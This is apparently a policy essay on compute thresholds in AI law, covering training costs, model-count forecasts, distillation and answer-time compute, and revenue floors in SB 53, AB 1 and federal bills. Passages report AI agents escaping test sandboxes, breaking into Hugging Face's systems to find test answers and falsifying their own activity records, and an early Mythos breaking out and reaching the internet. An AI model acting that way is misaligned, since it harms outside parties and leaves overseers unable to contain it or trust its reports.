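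The second pair of columns assumes a newer, faster and more expensive chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $4 an hour. Both prices are illustrative, and a developer that signs a long contract or owns its chips may pay much less.

| Training compute | Chip-hours, H100 | Cost at $2.50 | Chip-hours, newer chip | Cost at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 79,000 | $0.2 million | 28,000 | $0.1 million |
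| 10^25 FLOP | 7.9 million | $20 million | 2.8 million | $11 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 79 million | $200 million | 28 million | $110 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 790 million | $2 billion | 280 million | $1.1 billion |

These results fit the published estimates fairly well. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of training with 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The European Commission estimates that training with 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature analysis of the bill, described companies above 10^26 FLOP as spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

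The table covers only the final training run. Staff, data and failed experiments are extra and can cost more than the run itself. Even so, a small company can afford to reach the EU's lowest line, but a start-up needs substantial backing to reach 10^25. A company that can pay for 10^26 has usually raised money on a scale that few start-ups manage.

These costs are falling. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast that AI chips will become 1.65 times more efficient each year. If the hourly price of a chip stayed the same, the $20 million run would cost about $4.5 million after three years, and the $200 million run about $45 million. A line set at a fixed number of operations would therefore get cheaper to cross each year, and more developers could cross it even if their budgets didn't grow.

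### Why a fixed line catches more models each year

Kumar and Manning estimated how quickly this will happen while at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They started from the total compute the world will use for AI and divided it among models of different sizes.

They estimated the growth of total compute from two rates. Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while another analyst forecast that compute for all AI work would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave the second rate three times the weight of the first, which yields about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40% of total compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.

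The division of compute among models relies on a regularity in the data. If the largest model of a year used M compute in training, models that used m or less account for roughly (m/M)^k of that year's training compute, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. At k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band down use 9%. Each model in the lower band also uses about a tenth as much compute, so the two bands contain about the same number of models.

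The number of developers who can train at the largest scale also depends on how much of the year's training compute the largest run takes. If it takes half, at most two developers can do so, but if it takes 5%, twenty could. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between 5% and 50%, giving more weight to the smaller values because they expected more companies to compete. They ran the model 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models above each line by the end of each year, counting every model released by then, with the 90% interval in brackets.

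| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

A count of 65 to 90 models above 10^25 today would be close to the forecast for the end of 2026, though they agree partly because both extrapolate from the same database. Epoch AI's own projection of around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 also falls inside Kumar and Manning's interval, but this is weaker support than it looks because both forecasts extend trends in Epoch AI's data.

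Kumar and Manning also tested their model on past years, and its intervals contained every count from 2020 to 2023. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. Their medians are also more likely to be too low than too high, because the database includes only "notable" models, for example those with over 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million, and smaller models often meet none of these criteria.

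The growth in models overstates the growth in regulated companies. The totals include models that their developers have long since replaced, and one developer can account for many models. In 2025, thirty models came from a dozen developers, or two to three each. At that ratio, the 165 models forecast for 2028 would come from about 65 developers, and probably fewer, since companies keep adding models to their own lists. The number of new models released each year is a better measure of the yearly work for developers and regulators. The median forecast is that this number will rise from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028 for models above 10^25, and from 17 to 34 for those above 10^26.

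These counts can overstate or understate how many developers the law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules do not cover a model offered only in China and may not cover image and video generators. A company that modifies someone else's model may also have legal duties, but a count of original training runs would not include it.

### A line that moves with the largest model

A legislature could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of that run. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of roughly 6 to 35. A factor of about three would catch 6 to 8 a year, and a factor of about thirty would catch 20 to 24. The counts stay flat because the threshold rises with the largest training run.

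A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run is attractive to a regulator with a fixed number of staff. It is also attractive to a company that falls behind the leaders, because its duties lapse without any change in the law. With the largest runs near 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26 today. If one laboratory trained a model at 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a competitor's new model at 5 × 10^26 would not be covered.

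Whether that competitor should escape the rules depends on the danger. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen does not become safer when another company trains a bigger one. Kumar and Manning leave open the choice between a fixed and a moving line, which they say depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A moving line is favoured by the fact that defences improve and the strongest models tend to show new dangers first, while a fixed line is favoured by the fact that the biology does not change.

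A moving line is also hard to apply, because a developer would need to know its competitors' training compute to know its own duties, and most laboratories keep that figure secret. A legislature could fix this by having an agency announce the line once or twice a year.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. In it, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, and calls the excess a "compliance tax" on harmless models. A capability test would answer this objection better than any compute threshold, but regulators could not apply it until the model existed.

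The European Commission can already amend the EU's 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The main US federal bill would let its threshold move in only one direction.

### The fight over a line at 10^25

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked Congress for a lower line than the states had chosen. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but only for companies with over $500 million in AI-related revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models, publish the results, pay for independent evaluation and secure their systems. The government could block a dangerous release.

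On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it translated the company's framework into legislative language and had been shared with a few congressional offices (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The next day David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI adviser, attacked the draft on X and predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St. 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). On 30 November he argued that the rules would reach smaller firms and independent developers, and that richer laboratories could absorb the cost more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). EconoTimes put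 the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line of 10^25.

Sacks is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier. Under Kumar and Manning's model, lowering the American line from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in about 15 more new models each year. Sacks is also right that the burden would be proportionally heavier on smaller runs. At The Future Society's estimates of €1 million to €1.4 million per model, compliance would add around 5% to the cost of a $20 million run and under 1% to that of a $200 million run.

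But the size tests answer much of Sacks's objection. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model at 10^25, or even at 5 × 10^25, and Anthropic's framework would not apply to it. For the smallest company that qualifies by revenue, €1 million per model is about 0.2% of a year's sales. "Most of Silicon Valley" has neither $500 million in AI revenue nor $1 billion to spend on research. The companies with the most reason to worry are established software firms that sell AI products and could start training their own large models as the price falls. Sacks's "eventually" has some force for these firms, which are not start-ups, particularly if Congress never adjusts the dollar amounts.

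Sacks makes a familiar charge about regulation, that incumbents welcome rules that keep out rivals. In this case the incumbents would pay most of the cost. They are already above 10^26, so a lower line would not change their status, but it would extend duties to the smaller models they release alongside their best ones. Their smaller competitors would be exempt. If all 15 extra models cost €1 million each, the whole industry would pay about €15 million a year, too little to protect anyone's market. The total would be higher if the rules required expensive audits.

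Supporters of stricter safety rules also accused Anthropic of serving its own interests, but for the opposite reason. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model, and that the bill would override the state frontier laws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would change the bill, and Cimino promised clearer limits on the override of state law. The provisions Hashim criticized are better evidence of self-interest than the compute line, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to make the rules hard to enforce.

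The main rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same line as the states, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later substantial modifications count toward the total, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

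| Proposal | Compute threshold | Size test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Anthropic revising its leaked draft |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | In House committees |
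| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | In House committees |
| California's AB 1 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Amends SB 53, which has a $500 million revenue floor | Introduced 7 December |

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Very large developers would also need an assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, so it brings in no new companies on compute alone. It could add a laboratory with a large research budget but modest sales, which the states' revenue floor exempts from their heavier duties.

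The bill allows an Under Secretary of Commerce to raise the compute and dollar thresholds by regulation, but not to lower them. The official must review them at least every two years, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the thresholds because it takes more companies past them. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds, but that would require Congress to act.

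California may be the first to lower its line. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with stronger enforcement, evaluators embedded in the companies and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The clearest additions would be companies whose largest model is between that threshold and SB 53's 10^26. They would include Inflection, if it has trained nothing larger since Inflection-2, and Mistral, if it has not yet passed 10^26. Chinese developers in that range would also be covered if they offer their models in California. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's revenue floor, companies below it would have only the lighter duties.

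Mowshowitz, who endorses AB 1, expects opponents to call it regulatory capture and replies that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly backed it, but they spoke for themselves. A company's own lobbying would be better evidence of what it expects to gain. The embedded evaluators are likely to matter more here than the compute line, because an outside team working inside a company costs far more than a published document. If AB 1 required such a team at every developer above 10^25, whatever its revenue, Sacks's warning about smaller firms would be much more accurate.

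## Whether training compute picks out the most dangerous developers

AB 1 and Anthropic's draft bill would both set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and most of the debate about them has been over which companies would bear the compliance costs. Those costs are justified only if the threshold tends to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

The table below sorts models by whether the law covers them and whether they are dangerous, with an example of each of the four combinations. It uses the American threshold of 10^26. A model counts as dangerous if its developer or an outside tester found that it could give expert help with a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, or could not rule this out. This roughly follows the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, which also includes a model escaping its developer's control.

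| Cell | Example | Training compute | Evidence about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, dangerous | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | About 5 × 10^26, on Epoch AI's estimate | xAI reported scores far above expert virologists' on a test of laboratory troubleshooting |
| Covered, no danger shown | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Probably above 10^26 | OpenAI rated it below "high", the level at which its policy demands extra safeguards |
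| Not covered, dangerous | Some Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | Below 10^26, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish | They advanced the frontier; Anthropic could not rule out serious weapons help from its best model as early as May 2025 |
| Not covered, no danger shown | Llama-3 70B (Meta, 2024) | Just under 10^25 | Much stronger models have long since overtaken it |

The entries are rough because outsiders estimated the compute of the xAI and OpenAI models and because the developers chose their own tests. "No danger shown" is a weaker finding than "safe", since more thorough testing may find dangers that these tests missed.

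OpenAI's 2025 models show how quickly a ranking by training compute can diverge from a ranking by danger. In August, six months after GPT-4.5, the company released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as "high" for biological and chemical risk. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5, the less dangerous model.

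### Frontier models below the American line

In December 2026 McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute thresholds are based on a finding from the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which McCandlish co-wrote, that a model's performance improves predictably with compute, data and parameters.

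The statement gives no totals for individual models and no accounting method. A model at 9 × 10^25 and one at 9 × 10^24 both fit the description, but only the larger one would come under AB 1. If McCandlish counted the original training run and left out reinforcement learning, some of these models could be above 10^26 under California's definition, which includes it. Outsiders also cannot tell from the statement whether a particular model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, was above the line. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an early version of Mythos that broke out of an isolated system in April when a researcher challenged it to, and then built a route to the wider internet.

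Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It has asked Congress for a threshold of 10^25, and the case for that threshold is much stronger if frontier models can use less than 10^26. Customers and investors may also like to hear that the company needs less compute than its rivals. On the other hand, McCandlish was conceding that state law covers fewer of Anthropic's own models than most people assumed, and a lower threshold would give his company more work. The general direction of his claim is believable, but the claim is too vague to settle where a threshold should be.

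McCandlish's statement seems to conflict with the figure of about 10^27 for the leading models, which EconoTimes reported in its account of David Sacks's objections. Both can be true, because the 10^27 figure may describe the largest models anyone has trained, while McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases. A laboratory can train a very large model, use it to train a smaller one, and sell mainly the smaller one.

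SB 53 defines a frontier developer by whether it has trained a model above the line, so a single such model is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer. "Most" suggests that it has at least one. But the transparency report and the summary of risk assessments are due when a developer releases a *frontier model*, and the duty to report incidents also applies to frontier models. A Claude model below 10^26 does not meet that definition. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, so the public loses little for now, but it depends on the company's goodwill for reports on the models below the line.

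When the law was new, few people expected strong models to fall below its compute threshold so soon. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, so the rule looked narrow and well targeted. If some of the strongest models of 2026 fell below it, the rule covered the right companies but missed some of the models it should have covered.

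### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and some falsified records of their own activity.

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the event. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

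Compute had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had to report the incident. KQED explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But SB 53 also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt, and the exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the state could at least argue that the falsified logs called for a report. It would have been harder to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

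OpenAI clearly belongs in the "covered, dangerous" cell, yet the law still produced no report. Moving the compute threshold to 10^25, or even 10^20, would not have changed that, but a broader definition of an incident would have helped. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and later introduced AB 1, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

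Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the event because it had several triggers. He may be right, but SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold, so his claim assumes that at least one of the models exceeded it. KQED identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train either.

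California published a report on AI safety on 18 November, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Taken literally, "all" would remove the 10^26 training-compute threshold for basic duties and hold a two-person start-up to the same baseline as Google.

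Legislators have read it more narrowly so far. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as carrying out the report's recommendations and in places going further, and the bill keeps a compute threshold but sets it ten times lower. It also has sections on critical safety incidents, which address the failure in the Hugging Face case more directly than the lower threshold does.

### Better algorithms

Better engineering lets a developer build a more dangerous model without using more training compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 27 months. The same tenfold fall takes about 17 months at the fast end of the range and 47 at the slow end.

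*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, cites an open model from the Canadian developer Cohere. The model outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after GPT-4 came out, with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. This is limited evidence about training compute, because a small model trained on a great deal of text can use as many operations as a larger one trained on less. But Ball was right that matching a given level of performance was taking less compute over time.

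### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Because the teacher's training has already made those outputs good, the student needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. The developer has to train the expensive teacher only once and can then use it to produce cheap students.

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, people disagree about how much of the teacher's compute should count toward the student's total. The EU Act's recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is usually small beside the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues suggest counting the compute of a stronger model that the same developer recently used as a teacher. This would include the teacher's training compute when one company owns both models. It would not help if the student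 learned from a competitor's model through its public service, because the student's developer does not know how much compute went into the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated these savings in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* by surveying published experiments and converting each technique into an equivalent amount of training compute. The table applies their rates to a model whose developer would otherwise have needed 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold.

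| Technique | Saving in training compute | Training compute still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a trained model, including by distillation | Up to about 10 times | 2 × 10^25 or more |
| Expanding a trained model with new parameters and continuing its training | 20% to 76% | 4.8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer | About 100 times | 2 × 10^24 |
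| The same, for mathematics and coding, at 100,000 to 1 million times the usual compute | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 2 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 |

Distillation alone could bring this model below the American threshold but not the European one. Fine-tuning instead adds capability with little extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommend counting fine-tuning compute once it reaches 15% of the original, whereas California's law counts it from the first operation.

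These rates are approximate. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that they come from experiments not designed to measure them, and that a better estimate would need new research. Multiplying the rows together would also be wrong, since a distilled model may gain less from extra compute at answer time than the separate rates imply. When the paper was written, no known model had passed 10^26, so it extrapolates to scales that nobody had reached.

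### Computation while the model answers

A model can also use more compute after training, when it answers a user, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many attempts and choosing the best one. The user often decides how much of this compute to buy, and none of the five laws counts it toward a threshold.

Extra compute at answer time helps most with rare, valuable queries, which are the ones that worry legislators. With 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may answer about as well as one trained with 10^27. If a normal answer costs one cent, each of these answers would cost $1 to $10. A company serving millions of customers would rarely pay that much, but someone planning a serious attack, who needs a few very good answers, would readily pay it.

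The largest savings are limited to mathematics and coding, where a computer can check many attempts and keep a correct one. Parts of cyberattack work also fit this description, since an exploit either runs or fails. Biology fits much less well, because a wrong step in a laboratory protocol may not show up for weeks. At the top of the range, an answer that would otherwise cost one cent costs $1,000 to $10,000, which is too expensive for most users.

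Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take into account the computation a model uses to answer questions when they apply a threshold. Developers would probably struggle to comply, because they would have to predict before release how much computation their heaviest users would devote to a single question. Regulators would then have to convert that prediction into training compute at a rate that varies by subject. Testing the finished model with ample computation for each answer would measure more directly what it can do.

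### The case against compute lines, and the defence

In his essay, Ball also objects to compute thresholds in principle. He notes that a bank regulation that applies above a certain size works against firms' desire to grow. But firms already try to reduce compute because it is a cost, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to build the same capability with less, which makes the threshold less effective over time.

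Compute thresholds do give developers an extra incentive to use less compute, but it is small. A developer that halves a $200 million training run saves $100 million and, by The Future Society's estimates, might also avoid about €1.4 million in compliance work. Companies would have found nearly all of these efficiencies without any law, so legislators have to contend with improving efficiency whatever they do.

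Ball then argues that legislators have two bad options. If they raise the threshold with the frontier, it will cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability for less. If they leave it at 10^26, it will end up covering much of the industry, a prediction that Kumar and Manning's forecasts support. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, though he would accept reporting requirements at the very highest levels of compute. He would rely instead on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better practices for safety testing.

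Ball saw little value in rules that reached only the largest companies because "we know" that they take safety seriously and test their models heavily. That claim is much harder to make after the Hugging Face break-in. (After making this argument, Ball went to work for OpenAI, according to the list of advisers in a Carnegie report.) The largest companies also tend to reach new capabilities first, so a rule that covers only them could still give everyone else early warning.

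*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer in October 2024, after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, defends the thresholds mainly as a form of early warning. It does not name Ball, but it answers the same kind of objection. Regulators want to catch dangers that no model poses yet, and the article argues that these will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. It therefore recommends testing those models and restricting only the ones that fail. If a generation of models turns out to be harmless, regulators can raise the threshold.

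Transformer also argues that critics ignore what their alternative would cost start-ups. Without a compute threshold, regulators would have to test every new model, whereas a threshold exempts nearly all of them.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a compute threshold covers 50 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. If a full set of tests costs €500,000 per model, which is near The Future Society's figure for a small model, testing those 50 would cost €25 million. Testing the other 950 would cost €475 million, most of it paid by small firms, and would find five more dangerous models, at €95 million each.

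But regulators could also use a cheap automated screen to decide which models need full tests. Suppose the screen costs €5,000 per model, or €4.75 million for all 950. If it flags 30 of them for full tests, those cost another €15 million, and if it catches four of the five dangerous models, each costs about €5 million to find. All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the screen's accuracy. Still, Transformer seems to make the choice between full tests and none starker than it is. Some filter before the screen is also worth having, since even the screen would cost a hobbyist €5,000 to release a harmless model.

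McCandlish's statement challenges the weakest part of this defence, Transformer's assumption that the frontier models would be the ones with the most compute. If some of the models that advanced the frontier were below 10^26, a filter at that level missed the new dangers it was meant to catch. But frontier models may still rank among those with the most compute. A model at 8 × 10^25 is among the largest anyone has trained, and a filter set at 10^25 would catch it. On this evidence, the 10^26 threshold is too high, but a lower one could still work.

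### What a good trigger needs

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, distinguishes thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), on cost (training compute), on the model (its results on a dangerous-capability test) and on impact (how many people use it). Its starting rule is that the threshold should match the purpose of the law. A law meant to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities should, in principle, use tests of those capabilities.

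They also raise three practical questions about any measure used to trigger rules: when it can be known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate its compute before training, but learns a model's capabilities only afterwards and its impact only after release, which is too late for any duty that applies during training. They cite New York City's law on automated hiring tools as a warning about rules that outsiders can't check. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, and very few concluded that it did.

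Compute does fairly well by these standards, but Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not use it alone, because it does not measure how widely a model spreads, changes meaning as algorithms improve, and does not reflect the shift toward using more compute when models answer. If legislators use it at all, they write, it "may function best" as an initial filter. They also want the law to include a way to replace the measure, since adjusting the threshold would not help if compute stopped being informative.

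Their example of a developer that a bad trigger misses is DeepSeek, whose R1 they list among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek reported a cost of under $6 million for V3, the model beneath R1. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 3 million hours, or roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. R1 was therefore probably well below even the European threshold. It is less clear whether R1 was dangerous in the statutory sense, but a company can get close to the leaders at that cost, and others can follow.

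Capability triggers depend on risk evaluations, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which evaluations are trustworthy enough to carry legal weight. A developer that runs its own tests also has a reason to run them badly, since a low capability score exempts it from the rules.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 FLOP. This would have included efficient models that a compute threshold alone misses. But at the end of 2024 there was no known model above 10^26 FLOP, so developers would have had no known model to compare theirs with. The legislature removed the clause. A version that named an actual model or a list of test scores would have been much easier to apply.

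The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working two-stage rule. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate smaller models using other criteria, including benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model below the threshold. Catching such models depends on officials noticing them in time and being willing to act against a company that has only built a good model.

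A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has a stricter combination that requires a company to meet conditions on both scale and capability. Training above 10^26 FLOP is one of several measures of scale, alongside valuation, research spending and headcount. The company must also control AI systems that pass a capability test, which a new state commission would define (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). This design avoids burdening large firms that have only weak models, but it would not cover a capable model from a firm too small to qualify, the same problem that DeepSeek raises.

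SB 53 has no capability trigger. More than a year after the bill passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still lists which companies the law should cover among California's open design choices.

### What a line at 10^25 would correct

Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would correct the error McCandlish described, provided his models are above the new threshold. Most of these corrections would cost little, because a company like Anthropic already has the staff, safety framework and reporting procedure, so each extra model adds only its own evaluations and paperwork.

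Cutting the 10^26 threshold tenfold would not cover a model like R1, which used around 4 × 10^24 operations, or account for the compute a model uses when answering. It also would not have led to a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The new threshold would go out of date in a little over two years if algorithms keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, because developers could then match today's 10^26 models while staying below it.

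The lower threshold would also wrongly cover some developers whose models add little danger. A company that now trained a model in the class of the original GPT-4, using about 2 × 10^25 operations, would come under the law. Transformer judged in 2024 that asking such models about weapons yielded little more than a web search. The company would owe safety duties for a capability that users can already get elsewhere.

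Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the duties reduce risk. Covering the extra models would cost the industry roughly €15 million a year, and the state laws set the minimum for a catastrophe at $1 billion in property damage. The extra duties would justify their cost if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion event by about 1.5 percentage points, or of a $100 billion event by about 0.015 points. A 1.5-point cut looks out of reach for a rule that only requires published documents, but a 0.015-point cut seems attainable if the duties include real testing.

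A law could correct the McCandlish error without covering any more companies. It could keep 10^26 FLOP as the test of which developers it covers, then apply the duties to every model a covered developer releases that performs about as well as that developer's largest. That would bring in the strongest Claude models. It would still leave out a newcomer whose only model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was as good as Anthropic's.

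## Size tests on the firm: revenue floors and research spending

A new developer whose model crosses 10^26 FLOP still avoids most of California's duties if the developer's revenue is low. SB 53 sets a revenue floor as well as a compute threshold, and New York and Illinois have copied the floor. Lawmakers use training compute to guess which models are dangerous, and revenue to guess which developers can afford to comply. The revenue test is unreliable for companies that run on investors' money, as some AI laboratories do on a very large scale, because they may be able to afford compliance while earning little.

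### What the floor changes in SB 53

Every developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP has the lighter duties. It must produce the short transparency report, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk. It may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger, and it must tell them their rights. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also produce the safety framework and the risk summaries, and every quarter it must tell its directors about concerns that staff raise through its anonymous reporting channel.

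Only large developers face civil penalties. But under the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size, and the court may make the developer pay the employee's legal fees.

Scott Wiener told a hearing in September 2025 that the whistleblower protections also apply to smaller models, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), but this is true only if the developer has already trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. An engineer at a company that has never trained a model that large must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

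A developer that crosses the compute threshold meets that test permanently, because the definition includes anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. But its revenue status can change every January, since it depends on revenue in the previous calendar year.

### How $100 million became $500 million

When SB 53 reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, it had no size test. The draft included a finding that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP captured only "highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars. On 16 July the committee added a floor of $100 million in annual revenue and deleted that finding. In its analysis, the committee gave two reasons: it wanted to spare smaller start-ups, and Governor Newsom's expert working group had warned that compute works best as a first filter.

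The committee took the number from Anthropic, which had published it nine days earlier. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gave two examples of a possible cutoff: annual revenue of around $100 million, or yearly spending of around $1 billion on research or capital. The committee adopted only the revenue figure. The spending cutoff would also have covered a rich laboratory with no products to sell.

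The amendments of 5 September raised the floor to $500 million. The committee's second analysis lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, reported that the lighter terms for companies below $500 million came partly at the technology industry's request. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the talks. Wiener's staff told the newspaper they were unable to say who had made the individual edits.

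The industry was divided over the floor. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to it in a joint letter, which the committee reprinted, arguing that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". TechNet represents large technology companies, which gain nothing from a rule that exempts their smaller rivals. Investors in start-ups have the opposite interest.

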